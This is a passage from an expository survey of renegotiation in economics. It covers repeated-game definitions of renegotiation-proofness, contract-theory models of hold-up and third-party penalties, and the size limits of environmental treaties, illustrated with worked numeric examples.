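The definitions so far assume that an agreement loses its force once the players have renegotiated it. In 1988, DeMarzo assumed instead that a social norm continues to support the original agreement, so any player can insist on returning to it at any time. According to Farrell and Maskin, a renegotiation then succeeds only if it benefits every player both immediately and at every later point. DeMarzo found that in one class of two-player games, sufficiently patient players can sustain every feasible outcome that gives each of them more than their floor.

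Geir Asheim used a similar assumption in *Extending Renegotiation-Proofness to Infinite Horizon Games* (1991) to explain why players might turn down a waiver that appears to help them both. For example, suppose that in the agreement with one round of mutual cheating, the norm ignores whatever the players do in the punishment round and requires cooperation afterwards.

Player 1 cheats, so the norm requires a round of mutual cheating, in which each player would get 0. Player 1 proposes that they both cooperate instead, for 2 each. Player 2 agrees but then cheats, getting 3 and leaving player 1 with −1, which is worse for player 1 than the punishment. Player 2 now insists on returning to the norm. Player 2 broke only the agreement to waive the punishment, which doesn't violate the norm, so the two go back to cooperating.

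Player 1 can foresee this, and player 2 has the same reason to fear player 1. They cannot protect the waiver by agreeing to punish whoever breaks it, because that player would escape by invoking the norm, which gives a payoff of 2 in every later round. Because each player would cheat during the waived round, they carry out the punishment after all. In Asheim's general version, players who act on a waiver have both departed from the prescribed punishment, and the norm does not penalize simultaneous departures.

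The argument works only if returning to the norm gives a player a good payoff. If the norm required mutual cheating for ever, a player who broke the waiver could return only to a payoff of 0. The players could then replace the norm with an agreement to cooperate, backed by penance. With δ = 0.9, this agreement would give both of them more than 0 at every stage, so neither would ever want to return to the norm. Endless punishment therefore does not survive renegotiation here, although a single round does.

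A norm probably would not keep this much authority after the players had jointly set it aside. Player 1, who has just lost 1 by trusting player 2, is supposed to resume cooperation immediately because the original agreement requires it. Rabin's objection about broken promises applies to player 2 as much as to the first offender.

### Proposals that backfire

*Contestable Norms* (Safronov and Strulovici, 2018) models the negotiation explicitly. At the end of a round, one player may get a chance to propose a new agreement. If the other player accepts, the agreement takes effect. If the other player rejects it, the players can move to an outcome that rewards the one who refused and punishes the proposer.

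In one of Safronov and Strulovici's examples, two coworkers, Ann and Bob, are stuck in a pattern that gives each an average payoff of 0.5. Ann could propose a change that would give each of them 1. But if a rejection leads to an outcome that gives Bob 2 and Ann 0, Bob will reject the proposal, so Ann never makes it. Safronov and Strulovici compare this to traditions whose critics lose status or possessions while their defenders gain.

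Requests for a waiver can backfire in the same way. In the agreement with one round of mutual cheating, with δ = 0.9, an offender who accepts the punishment expects an average payoff of 1.8. Suppose that if the offender asks for leniency and the victim refuses, the offender has to do penance instead, which gives the offender 1.7 and the victim 2.1. The victim will then refuse full forgiveness, which is worth only 2. Any offer that gives the victim at least 2.1 leaves the offender with at most 1.7, so the offender does better by not asking.

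Even endless mutual cheating survives if proposers are punished harshly enough. After a rejection, the proposer could do penance for a little over ten rounds, which would lower the proposer's average payoff to 0 and give the other player 8/3, the most any self-enforcing agreement could provide. Nobody would then gain by proposing an end to the cheating.

The general result depends on how much the players' interests conflict. If they can make proposals often, each must get at least roughly their payoff from the outcome that is best for the other player. In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 0, so very patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs above 0, including very wasteful ones. If the same outcome is best for both players, it is the only one that survives frequent proposals. The ability to pay each other can therefore make things worse, by letting players fine whoever suggests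 an improvement and reward whoever rejects it.

In the theory, a norm that treats helpful suggestions as offences can last once it exists, even between two people who can talk freely, because a proposal to abandon the norm can be punished in the same way. It is less clear why the parties to a new agreement would choose such a norm, unless they saw that it would protect their threats.

Safronov and Strulovici have since studied nearly the opposite behaviour. In the newer model, which Safronov described in 2025, players who get a chance to renegotiate always agree to cooperate efficiently, and they renegotiate as often as they can without destroying cooperation. Punishments therefore last only as long as needed to deter cheating. For two firms that share a monopoly and punish cheating with a price war, this leads to essentially one division of the profit. Each firm's share is proportional to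 what it could gain by cheating, so a firm that could gain twice as much as its rival gets two thirds. Safronov acknowledges that players might not always forgive so quickly, but values the model because economists can test its prediction.

### When talks fail

Miller and Watson, in *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, let the players negotiate and pay each other before every round. If they agree, they choose the plan with the highest joint payoff that they can sustain. Each player gets what they would have got without an agreement, plus a fixed share of the gain that represents their bargaining power. If they fail to agree, no money changes hands, and they may play wastefully until they next talk. How they play then can depend on earlier offences, but unlike in *Contestable Norms*, it cannot depend on who proposed what in the failed talks.

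Miller and Watson mainly argue that how players behave when they disagree determines how much cooperation they can sustain when they agree. Suppose that, in the prisoner's dilemma with equal bargaining power, failed talks after an offence would lead to a round of mutual cheating. Cooperating instead would raise the joint payoff from 0 to 4. The players split this gain equally, so each gets 2 and neither pays the other. The threat of mutual cheating therefore fails to deter an offence, because the offender does as well as if it had never happened.

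Now suppose that failed talks would lead to a round of penance, with −1 for the offender and 3 for the victim. Cooperation raises the joint payoff from 2 to 4, and an equal split of the gain gives each player 1 more than the penance would. The offender should end up with 0 and the victim with 4, so they cooperate and the offender pays the victim 2. A player who cheats gains 1 and loses 2 a round later, so cheating is deterred if δ is at least 1/2. The players never carry out the penance, but it determines the size of the payment. No other fallback gives a lower threshold in this game.

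In other games, the joint payoff can depend heavily on who has the bargaining power. The model also has a solution at every discount factor, which the strict standard does not guarantee. But it requires the players to expect wasteful behaviour from each other when talks fail. Miller and Watson point to strikes and lockouts, in which workers and firms destroy value while they disagree. These are only indirect evidence, because players in the model always reach an agreement. Miller and Watson would need to add something like private information or excessive optimism to explain a strike.

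Payments also help under Farrell and Maskin's strict standard. In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments*, Baliga and Evans (2000) considered whether players could avoid waste completely by continuing to cooperate while the offender pays a fine. This scheme fails in the prisoner's dilemma because the offender could refuse to pay and cheat again for a payoff of 3. Deterring both players would require giving each at least 3 in normal times, but their joint payoff is only 4.

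The offender therefore spends one round playing to the victim's advantage and also pays a fine. Cooperation then resumes, but the offender keeps paying in every later round, which holds the offender's payoff close to the floor. The victim gets at least as much as any weakly renegotiation-proof agreement could provide, and so has no reason to renegotiate. To make such payments possible, Baliga and Evans assume that in every round each player receives more than three times the largest payoff in the game.

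An offender might consider such terms so unfair that they would refuse to pay even if refusing left them worse off. Baliga and Evans reply that it is not clearly unfair to hold people to an agreement they entered voluntarily, and that the players in their model care only about their own payoffs. Experiments are needed to find out whether real people behave like this.

### The same game under each definition

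The table applies each definition to the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used here, with δ = 0.9, and shows which agreements survive. The first three agreements sustain cooperation with different punishments. Under the fourth, the players cheat in every round, whatever has happened before. Players can pay each other only in Miller and Watson's model, where they have equal bargaining power and the punishment is what would follow if talks failed. In the entries for Pearce and for Abreu and colleagues, the players do not randomise.

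| | Endless mutual cheating after an offence | One round of mutual cheating | One round of penance | Cheating in every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Subgame perfection** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Farrell and Maskin, weak** | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Farrell and Maskin, strict** | No | No | Yes | No |
| **Bernheim and Ray** | No | No | Yes | No |
| **Pearce** | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Abreu and colleagues** | No | Yes | No | No |
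| **DeMarzo and Asheim** | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Safronov and Strulovici** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Miller and Watson** | No | No | Yes | No |

Every definition allows cooperation in this game, but they allow different punishments. Kivinen and Kuzmics write that theorists disagree about how to strengthen the weak test but hardly dispute that it is a necessary condition. The second column shows that this claim is too strong, because a punishment of one round of mutual cheating fails the weak test but passes four of the rival definitions of renegotiation-proofness, as well as subgame perfection. Kivinen and Kuzmics's own result, that a minister cannot get close to the ideal outcome by threatening to ignore a dishonest official, also holds under stricter versions of the weak test, but it may not hold if the official would suffer for asking the minister to start afresh.

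The choice of definition matters most when the victim cannot profit from punishing. In the prisoner's dilemma the victim can profit through the offender's penance, and only Abreu and colleagues reject that punishment. If the only available punishment hurts everyone, as a price war does, it deters only if something stops the parties from agreeing to cancel it. In these models, the obstacle can be distrust of the offender, the lack of a milder threat that would work, a norm that either party can invoke, or a penalty for asking to cancel.

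## Contract theory: penalties enforced by an outsider

Parties to a contract can leave punishment to an outsider, such as a court that orders a payment or a program that moves the money, while players in a repeated game have to punish each other. The victim then cannot waive the penalty alone, but both parties can still sign a release, as in the opening example, because courts and programs follow the contract in force when they act.

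Contract theorists encountered this problem in commerce, where the parties mostly want to encourage investment and the penalty is often just that the deal collapses. Their models show how much an outside enforcer can achieve when the parties can still change its instructions.

### Revising the price before delivery

Oliver Hart and John Moore's *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988) models a buyer and a seller who may trade one item. They sign a contract, and then each invests in ways that pay off only if they trade with each other. Next, both learn v, the item's value to the buyer, and c, the seller's cost of supplying it. They can exchange messages and revise the contract until the delivery date. On that date they trade if both are willing, and afterwards a court enforces the payments.

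Unlike the parties, the court cannot observe v, c or the investments. It sees only whether the trade took place. If it did not, the court cannot tell whether the seller failed to deliver or the buyer refused to accept. In its simplest form, the contract therefore names two amounts for the buyer to pay, p₁ if they trade and p₀ if they do not. Hart and Moore also assume that nothing in the contract can stop the parties from agreeing to replace it with another.

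On the delivery date, the buyer is willing to trade if v is at least p₁ − p₀, and the seller is willing if c is at most p₁ − p₀. Hart and Moore's Proposition 1 describes what happens in each of four cases. The last column gives an example for a contract with p₀ = 0 and p₁ = 6.

| Case | Do they trade? | Buyer pays | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| v < c | No | p₀ | Value 5, cost 8: pays 0 |
| v ≥ p₁ − p₀ ≥ c | Yes | p₁ | Value 10, cost 4: pays 6 |
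| v ≥ c > p₁ − p₀ | Yes | p₀ + c | Value 10, cost 8: pays 8 |
| p₁ − p₀ > v ≥ c | Yes | p₀ + v | Value 5, cost 3: pays 5 |

The parties revise the price in the last two cases. With a value of 10 and a cost of 8, trading creates a gain of 2, but the seller would lose 2 by delivering at the contract price of 6. To save the deal, the buyer offers 8. The seller may ask for 9, but the buyer can ignore the request. On the delivery date, a seller who holds a signed offer of 8 does no worse by delivering than by refusing, so the threat to refuse is not credible. The new price just covers the seller's cost, and the buyer keeps the whole gain.

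A penalty for failing to deliver would not preserve the original price. Suppose the contract makes the seller pay the buyer 5 if they do not trade, so that p₀ = −5. The seller now prefers to deliver at 6, losing 2 instead of 5. But the buyer would get 4 by accepting the item and 5 by refusing it, because the court cannot tell who refused and makes the seller pay either way. This is the fourth case, since p₁ − p₀ is 11, and the seller has to cut the price to 5 to get the buyer to accept.

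These revisions discourage investment. Suppose the seller could have spent 1 on a machine that would cut the cost of supply from 8 to 6.5. The machine would save more than it cost. But the revised price equals the seller's cost, so it would also fall from 8 to 6.5. The buyer would get the entire saving, and the seller would lose the 1 spent on the machine.

The parties could avoid this if p₁ − p₀ always lay between cost and value. They would then never revise the price, and each would keep the full return on an investment that lowered its own cost or raised its own value. Often no such price difference exists. For example, if cost and value could turn out to be either 8 and 10 or 3 and 5, no single number lies between them in both cases. Hart and Moore showed that the parties then generally invest too little.

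The result depends heavily on the court not knowing who refused. Watson (2001), in *Contract, Mechanism Design, and Technological Detail*, notes that Georg Nöldeke and Klaus Schmidt found no underinvestment in the same model when the court can verify what each party did.

### When the enforcer cannot tell who is at fault

A contract could also require both parties to report what happened and base the payments on their reports. If the reports conflict, at least one party is lying, and the contract could discourage lying by requiring an outcome that hurts both, such as destroying the goods. Maskin and Moore (1999), in *Implementation and Renegotiation*, examined what such contracts can achieve if the parties renegotiate every wasteful outcome.

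The parties will renegotiate any outcome that wastes something, so the total they share is the same whatever the contract specifies. If they care only about their average income, each can lose only what the other gains, so the contract can punish either of them but not both at once.

In one of Maskin and Moore's examples, the seller can invest to raise the item's value to the buyer. Suppose the investment costs the seller 4 and raises that value from 4 to 10. The item is worth nothing to the seller. Both parties know whether the seller invested, but the court does not. The parties split any gain from bargaining equally.

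The investment adds 6 to the item's value and costs 4, but the seller will make it only if it raises the price by at least 4. Without a contract, the parties would bargain to a price of 5 after an investment and 2 otherwise, a difference of only 3. A contract that sets a price of 9 and lets the buyer refuse does not solve this. It is meant to make the buyer accept only an item worth 10, but the buyer can refuse that item too and then bargain for it, so the price is again 5 or 2.

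No two-party contract does better. Suppose the seller reports having invested and the buyer denies it. The court hears the same two statements whichever party is lying, so it must give the same order. If it orders a sale at some price, the price does not depend on whether the seller invested. If it forbids the sale and orders the buyer to pay an amount T, the parties trade anyway, and the buyer pays T + 5 if the seller invested and T + 2 if not. After a dispute, the buyer therefore pays at most 3 more if the seller invested than if the seller did not.

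The buyer therefore admits to an investment only if the agreed price is no higher than the payment after a dispute. A seller who has not invested admits this only if the agreed price is no lower than what the seller would receive after a dispute. As a result, the agreed prices with and without investment cannot differ by more than 3 either, so the seller does not invest. Maskin and Moore write that the seller cannot recoup "more than fifty cents of every dollar" of benefit to the buyer.

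The same reasoning applies to a breach that the enforcer can detect but cannot attribute. Suppose two firms share a secret process, and each could gain 4 by leaking it. If it leaks, the court will know that one of them did it, but not which. A contract can require firm A to pay firm B after a leak, but B then profits from leaking. Deterring both would require A to pay B more than 4 and B to pay A more than 4 after the same leak, which is impossible. Tossing a coin to decide who pays leaves each firm with an expected penalty of zero. The firms could instead agree to burn 5 each after any leak. This would deter both if they had to go through with it, but once a leak has happened, they would rather cancel the agreement and keep the 10.

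Even weak evidence about which firm leaked can be enough to deter leaks. Suppose the court identifies the right firm 60 percent of the time and makes whichever firm it names pay the other. A firm that leaks then pays with probability 0.6 and receives the same amount with probability 0.4, so its expected penalty is a fifth of the payment. Any payment above 20 deters both firms, provided they can afford it and do not mind the risk of paying for the other's leak.

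Additional parties help if they know what happened. Maskin and Moore note that with three or more informed parties, an enforcer can identify a single liar by comparing that party's statement with the others'. The liar can then pay the others, so no money has to be wasted. If three firms share the secret and none knows who leaked it, the problem is the same as with two, because payments among the firms add up to zero and so cannot leave all three worse off.

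### Fines for proposing a change

A contract might protect a penalty by punishing anyone who proposes to waive it. In *Contestable Norms*, players turned against whoever suggested a change, and a court could impose a fine.

Hart and Moore objected in a footnote that parties can hide a modification from the court. The court can fine only proposals it learns about, and both parties welcome a proposal to cancel a wasteful penalty. If the fine went to the party who received the proposal, that party might report it to collect the money, which would make it risky to propose first. But the parties could use a go-between, or jointly cancel the clause before discussing anything else.

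Someone outside the agreement could collect the fine instead. *The Demand for Immutable Contracts* (Davis, 2006) notes that a single third party has an incentive to sell a release, which is the same weakness Schelling found in the house buyer's bet.

### Fines paid to a third party

A third party is more useful as the recipient of the original penalty. Suppose the two firms with the secret process agree that each will pay 5 to a hospital if it leaks. Neither firm now gains by leaking. After a leak, the hospital is owed 10 and would not accept less, so the firms cannot save anything by buying a release. Bengt Holmström proposed this kind of outsider in 1982 for teams whose members cannot prove who shirked.

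Maskin and Moore show that a third party also solves their investment problem. With the numbers above, the contract could set a price of 4 if the seller admits to not having invested. If the seller claims to have invested, the buyer can either pay 10 for the item or dispute the claim. A dispute blocks the sale under the contract, and the buyer pays the third party 6.5. The buyer and seller may then bargain over the item as before.

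If the seller has really invested, the buyer breaks even by paying 10. Disputing the claim would lower the price to 5, but the buyer would lose 1.5 after the fine, so the buyer pays. If the claim is false, the item is worth only 4, so the buyer would lose 6 by paying 10. Disputing lowers the price to 2, and the buyer loses only 4.5 even with the fine. The buyer therefore disputes false claims, and a seller who has not invested does better to admit it and receive 4. Investing costs the seller 4 but raises the price by 6, from 4 to 10. The third party doesn't need to know anything about the item and ends up collecting nothing.

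Watson nevertheless excludes payments to outsiders from his model because, he argues, the two parties would rewrite their instructions just before the court acted. The hospital's claim would fail in the same way if the firms could cancel it without asking. The arrangement therefore requires an outsider who both receives the money and must consent before anyone can cancel the debt. A member with a veto over waivers could play a similar part in an AI agreement.

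Hart and Moore also objected, in another footnote, that the third party might collude with one of the original two against the other. In the example, the buyer and the third party could secretly agree to share the fine. The buyer would then dispute even a true claim, pay the fine of 6.5, get most of it back and buy the item for 5. The two colluders would have 5 to divide, whereas they would have had nothing if they had been honest. The seller would foresee this and not invest. Hart and Moore conceded that the scheme could work if the parties had an arbitrator they could trust to be honest.

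Baliga and Sjöström, in *Contracting with Third Parties* (2009), answered that even a corruptible third party can be enough. Hart and Moore had allowed colluders to make any side deal they liked, as if they were a single party. Baliga and Sjöström instead assume that a side contract faces the same limits as the original. Its judge, which may be a computer program, can observe what goods changed hands but not the statements or payments the parties made under the original contract.

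Suppose an architect and a builder have a contract with a third party, and the builder conspires with the third party to make the architect pay a fine. In a side contract, the third party promises the builder a share. Once the money arrives, the third party can tell the judge of the side contract that the builder never sent the message that triggers the fine, and that there is nothing to share. The judge cannot tell who is lying. The builder can foresee this, so has no reason to join the conspiracy.

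This defence depends on the payments being secret. A program that recorded its payments on a public ledger would weaken it, because the terms of the side contract could then depend on whether the fine had arrived. If the side deal were public too, the original contract could include a penalty for it. The third party is least reliable where everyone can see the fines but not the bribes. The argument also assumes that colluders need a judge to enforce their side contract, but people who deal with each other often may be able to rely on trust.

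### Acting before the parties can talk

In Maskin and Moore's model, the parties always have time to renegotiate after they learn what outcome the contract prescribes and before that outcome takes effect. Watson showed that much depends on this interval.

In one of his examples, an advertising agency prepares a campaign for a masonry supplier, which must decide just before a trade show whether to use it. If the agency has made a special effort, using the campaign is worth 5 to the supplier and 3 to the agency, which gains publicity. Without that effort, using it is worth nothing to either. The effort is worthwhile if it costs less than 8. The two divide any gains from bargaining equally.

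Suppose first that the court decides whether to use the campaign, after hearing from the parties. The supplier can tell the court that it does not want the campaign and then renegotiate before the court acts. Using a good campaign would create a gain of 8, of which the agency gets half. By the same argument as in the investment problem, no contract can reward the agency's effort with more than 4, so the agency will not make an effort that costs 5.

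Now suppose the supplier decides whether to use the campaign, and the contract makes it pay slightly less than 5 if it does and nothing if it does not. The supplier will use a good campaign and decline a worthless one. It might threaten to decline a good one to get a discount, but the agency can ignore the threat, because at the deadline the supplier does better by using the campaign, and after the show it is too late to make another deal. The agency gets almost 8 if it made the effort and nothing if it did not, so it will make almost any effort that is worthwhile.

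This works less well if the supplier has to make the effort, because no contract can then reward it with more than 5 of the 8. But Watson's example shows that the effect of renegotiation depends on whether the parties can still talk after the last act that matters.

The same principle helps fast penalties. Suppose a program destroys the cheater's deposit within a second of an offence. Both parties may regret the loss, but they have nothing left to waive. Before the offence, the future victim would have refused to switch the program off. However, a false alarm also destroys the deposit before anyone can check whether an offence occurred. A penalty that lasts for years, such as a trade ban, lacks this protection because the parties can lift whatever part remains.

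Maskin and Moore describe a way to punish both parties at once if both dislike risk. When a dispute arises, the contract makes them gamble with each other for a large sum. Both would prefer to cancel the gamble before it takes place, but afterwards the winner will not give the money back. The gamble therefore has to happen automatically and immediately, before the parties can call it off. Maskin and Moore note that they disagree with each other about whether this is practicable.

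Maskin and Moore disagree about the premise of their own paper. Maskin and Jean Tirole have argued that fully rational parties should be able to commit not to renegotiate, while Moore and Hart have argued the opposite. Whether parties can make this commitment depends partly on the law.

### The law on clauses that forbid change

English and American courts generally do not give effect to the simplest remedy, a clause stating that no later agreement can change the contract. In *Beatty v Guggenheim Exploration Co* (1919), an employer had orally consented to an investment by an employee, although their contract did not allow oral waivers. Benjamin Cardozo, then a judge on New York's highest court, wrote: "The clause which forbids a change, may be changed like any other." He held that no limit people place on themselves can destroy their power to contract again.

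Lawmakers and courts have since allowed parties to require that any change to their contract be in writing. The Uniform Commercial Code, which most American states follow for sales of goods, permits such clauses, and the UK Supreme Court upheld one in 2018 in Rock Advertising v MWB Business Exchange, a dispute over an office licence. These clauses prevent arguments about who said what, but they do little to protect a penalty, because two parties who want to cancel it can agree to do so in writing.

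An outright ban on changes goes further, and Davis found no reported case of anyone asking an English or American court to enforce one in a two-party contract. Sending disputes to a private arbitrator with instructions to ignore later changes does not clearly help, because the parties can also agree to change the arbitration clause and so remove the arbitrator's authority.

Jolls (1997), in *Contracts as Bilateral Commitments*, argued that the law should make it easier for parties to bind themselves. Lawyers usually think of a contract as each party's commitment to the other. Jolls pointed out that both parties may also benefit from being held to the contract when they later agree that they want to change it.

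Davis illustrates one of Jolls's arguments with a software developer who builds a website for a retailer. The retailer cannot observe how hard the developer works, so it offers a bonus that depends on how many people visit the site. Once the developer has finished, the bonus can no longer affect the work, but it still exposes the developer to the risk that the site is unpopular. If the developer minds this risk more than the retailer does, both gain by replacing the bonus with a fixed payment, just as both parties gain by removing a penalty after an offence. A developer who expects the bonus to be replaced will not work harder to earn it.

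Davis nevertheless doubts that businesses have much need for unchangeable contracts. Businesses that signed them would lose the flexibility to respond to new circumstances, and a party who asked for one might arouse suspicion. Courts already refuse to enforce some changes, such as those one party obtained through duress.

Davis mainly argues that businesses could already make their contracts nearly unchangeable. A contract could require that any benefit from a modification go to a trust with many beneficiaries. The parties would then gain nothing from a change unless they bought releases from all the beneficiaries, which would be impractical. This resembles Schelling's idea of betting with many people at once. Davis argues that courts would probably enforce such a trust, and that familiar financial contracts already contain its main elements. Yet Davis found no sign that anyone used it to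 prevent modifications, and concluded that few parties would benefit much.

That conclusion is plausible for ordinary commerce, where the usual remedy for a breach is a transfer penalty, which needs no special device to protect it. It is less informative about agreements between states, where the available penalties often hurt both sides.

Some organisations do restrict renegotiation for their members. Collective agreements in several professional sports leagues limit how far a player and a team can change the player's contract. The baseball players' union rejects changes that offer the player no actual or potential benefit. In December 2003 it blocked a pay cut that Alex Rodriguez was willing to accept to join the Boston Red Sox. Rodriguez and the team could not waive the rule by themselves because it belonged to the whole union, which worried about the effect on other players' salaries.

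### Making renegotiation less likely

Holden and Malani (2019), in *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?*, observe that parties often renegotiate liquidated damages, the sums a contract sets in advance for a breach, once they come due. Courts may also refuse to enforce such a sum if it exceeds the actual loss. Holden and Malani propose putting the damages into a smart contract, a program that executes transactions automatically. They argue that if the program runs on a blockchain, a shared record that is extremely costly to alter, neither the parties nor a court could in practice stop the payment.

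Such a program can guarantee the payment but cannot control what the recipient does with the money afterwards. A victim who receives damages has no reason to return them. If the program pays a third party who is secretly friendly to the cheater, the cheater may get some of the money back.

Most obstacles make renegotiation less likely without ruling it out. *The Screening Cost of Liquidity* (2026) models a promised payment that the payer escapes through renegotiation with probability λ. The recipient then values each promised dollar at 1 − λ dollars, so the payer does best to rely less on the promise and pay more in advance.

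A larger penalty can compensate for a known chance of forgiveness, λ. If λ is 0.6, a penalty has to be 25 to deter as much as a penalty of 10 that is always enforced. But if the victim's loss grows along with the cheater's, both have a stronger reason to cancel the larger penalty, so λ may rise.

### A contract that is costly to replace

An unstoppable program also can't be corrected, so people who deploy smart contracts often keep the power to change them. *Smart Contracts and the Coase Conjecture* (Brzustowski, Georgiadis-Harris and Szentes, 2023) shows that a contract can still bind its author to some extent, even if the author may replace it at any time.

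Suppose a seller has a single durable item that the buyer values at 10 with probability 80 percent and at 2 otherwise, and only the buyer knows which. A seller who could commit to charging 10 forever would earn 8 on average. But if the buyer turns down a price of 10, the seller is tempted to lower it. A buyer who values the item at 10 can foresee this and wait. The economist Ronald Coase conjectured that a seller who could change prices very frequently would have to charge little more than 2 almost from the start.

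Brzustowski and colleagues let the seller offer a contract that runs by itself from one period to the next. At the start of each period, the seller may scrap it and offer another without the buyer's consent. Under the contract, the buyer reports a value once, and the report is kept secret even from the seller.

In one version of their construction for the values above, a buyer who reports 10 gets the item in the first period with a probability of about 94 percent, at a price of about 5.26. A buyer who reports 2 gets nothing in that period. In every later period, a buyer who is still waiting gets the item with a small fixed probability and pays the reported value.

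Suppose there are 100 such buyers, of whom 80 value the item at 10 and 20 value it at 2. In the first period, 75 of the 80 buy it. That leaves 5 buyers who value it at 10 and 20 who value it at 2, and the seller cannot tell them apart. A seller who scrapped the contract could charge 10 and sell to 5 buyers, or charge 2 and sell to all 25. Either price would bring in 50, or 2 per remaining buyer, and no other new contract would earn more.

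The old contract can do better because its prices depend on what each buyer reported. It charges some of the remaining buyers 10 and the others 2, for an average of 3.60. Delay lowers the present value of these sales, but the contract sets the probability of a sale so that the seller still expects slightly more than 2 per buyer and therefore keeps the contract. If δ is 0.9, for example, each remaining buyer gets the item with a probability of about 14 percent per period, and the contract is worth about 2.22 per buyer.

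A buyer who values the item at 10 has no reason to report 2, because the chance of a lower price later is worth no more than the likely purchase now. The seller earns about 4.44 on average over the whole contract. That is well below 8 but more than twice what Coase predicted, and it stays the same as δ approaches 1.

The seller keeps the contract because replacing it would destroy valuable information. Most penalties lack this protection. After an offence, the cheater and the victim usually both know what happened and how much the penalty will hurt each of them, so they can cancel it without losing information. Brzustowski and colleagues distinguish their model from renegotiation by mutual consent. Their seller acts alone and cannot make the buyer reveal the value again. Two parties who both wanted a new contract could choose to give it the information stored in the old one.

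A penalty might still gain some protection if cancelling it also meant losing something the parties valued. Suppose a program held confidential inspection records that two governments relied on, and any change to the penalty would erase them. In the opening example, a waiver saves the parties 14, so they would keep the penalty if the records were irreplaceable and worth more than 14 to them together. But the governments would also lose the records whenever they corrected a mistake in the program, and they would have a strong reason to keep copies.

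The theorem also assumes that the seller cannot interrupt a sale the contract has ordered for the current period. Under the same assumption, the parties could not cancel a penalty due in the period of the offence, but they could still cancel one due later.

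## Treaties with many members

In a two-party agreement, both parties must consent to a waiver. With three or more, the offender might need the consent of every member, a majority, or a single ally. Farrell and Maskin noted that their results extend easily to larger groups, but they doubted that their definitions suited such groups, because they had assumed that renegotiation requires every player's consent, and some players could instead make a deal among themselves.

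Economists who study environmental treaties have made different assumptions about who must consent. A simple model shows how much this choice matters. In each round, N countries decide whether to restrain themselves, for example by cutting emissions. A country that does so loses c and gives b to every country, including itself, where b < c < bN. It therefore has a net loss of c − b if it restrains itself alone, but a net gain of bN − c if every country does the same. The examples below use b = 1, c = 3.5 and δ = 0.9.

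### When every member punishes

The two-player penance has an obvious extension. After an offence, the offender restrains itself for one round while all the others withhold their restraint. Each of the others then receives b from the offender's effort. If they forgave the offence instead, each would get bN − c. Punishing is at least as good for them only if b ≥ bN − c, or

N ≤ 1 + c/b.

With c/b = 3.5, the treaty can have at most four members. In a treaty of four, each punisher gets 1 during the punishment and would get 0.5 by forgiving. In a treaty of five, each would get 1 by punishing and 1.5 by forgiving, so everyone would prefer to waive the punishment.

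Barrett derived this limit for very patient countries in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) and published it in *A Theory of Full International Cooperation* (1999). His version also covers cases in which a country gains more from others' restraint if it restrains itself too. The limit can be as low as two countries, but with b = 1 and c = 149 it is 150, and each country in a treaty of that size gives up 149 to receive 150. The inequality implies that no member of a treaty within the limit has a net gain greater than b, the benefit it gets from one country's restraint. Barrett concluded that nearly all the world's countries can cooperate fully only when they gain little from it.

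A strong norm of keeping promises would not raise the limit. In a second model, Barrett assumed that countries always comply with treaties they have signed, but are free not to sign. With the numbers used here, four countries sign. If one of them stayed out, each of the other three would gain 3 from restraint and lose 3.5, so they would abandon it. The fourth stays in to prevent this. A fifth country would lose 3.5 by joining and gain only 1, so it stays out. Most countries therefore never join, and the treaty fails even though its members comply.

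These results rest on strong assumptions, which Helland and Hovi (2004) list in *The Theory of Full International Cooperation*. For example, all countries are identical, they choose between full restraint and none, and they can punish only by dropping their own restraint. Helland and Hovi also tested two of the model's predictions in a laboratory designed to match it, namely that more players would cooperate if cooperation cost more and that the number of cooperators would not depend on group size. They found very little support for either.

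### When a few members punish

The limit arises because everybody punishes, which greatly reduces the innocent members' payoffs. Suppose instead that only k members withhold restraint for one round, while the offender and everyone else restrain themselves. The table gives each country's payoff in that round for a ten-member treaty.

| | Offence forgiven | All nine others punish | Three others punish |
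|---|---|---|---|
| **Offender** | 6.5 | −2.5 | 3.5 |
| **Each punisher** | 6.5 | 1 | 7 |
| **Each bystander** | 6.5 | – | 3.5 |

A punisher saves c by withholding restraint, but loses b for each of the k punishers, including itself. It gains if bk is below c, so k can be at most c/b. An offender gains c − b in the round of the offence and loses bk in the next, so the punishment deters it if δbk ≥ c − b. Together, the two conditions are

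(c/b − 1)/δ ≤ k ≤ c/b.

With the numbers used here, k, the number of punishing countries, must lie between 2.78 and 3.5, so three countries punish. The same calculation shows that the offender will accept the punishment if refusing would restart it, and that a bystander will keep restraining itself if it would otherwise become the next offender. These conditions do not depend on N, the number of members, so three punishers are enough for a treaty with ten members or 190, provided that a waiver needs every member's consent, because the three would refuse theirs.

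Barrett had considered this kind of punishment in an appendix and rejected it, because the bystanders would want to renegotiate. He conceded that requiring every innocent country to prefer the punishment might be too strict, so he also let the innocent countries compensate one another. The old limit then returns, because each punisher saves c but lowers the payoff of each of the N − 1 innocent countries by b. The innocent countries therefore lose as a group whenever N exceeds 1 + c/b. In the treaty with ten members, the three punishers gain 1.5 in total and the six bystanders lose 18.

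Later work mostly requires only that some innocent country prefers the punishment. *Regional versus global cooperation for climate control* (Asheim, Froyn and colleagues, 2006) compares one global treaty with two regional ones, in which only countries from the offender's own region punish it. *Literature Review of Repeated Game Analyses on International Environmental Agreements* (Fujita and Takashima, 2016) reports that using two regional treaties can double the number of participants. In the model used here, two regions of four countries each can cooperate fully. After an offence, the offender's three neighbours get 5 each by punishing and would get 4.5 each by forgiving. The four countries in the other region lose 3 each, but they have no say in whether to waive the punishment.

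In 2008, Camilla Bretteville Froyn and Jon Hovi dropped the regions and limited only the number of punishers, which allowed every country to take part. In *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* (2009), Asheim and Holtsmark extended the result to countries that can choose any level of emissions, and proved that sufficiently patient countries can always sustain an efficient climate treaty that passes the weak test. Under that test, countries can therefore have a demanding treaty with many members, whereas Barrett had suggested that they must choose between strict terms and wide membership.

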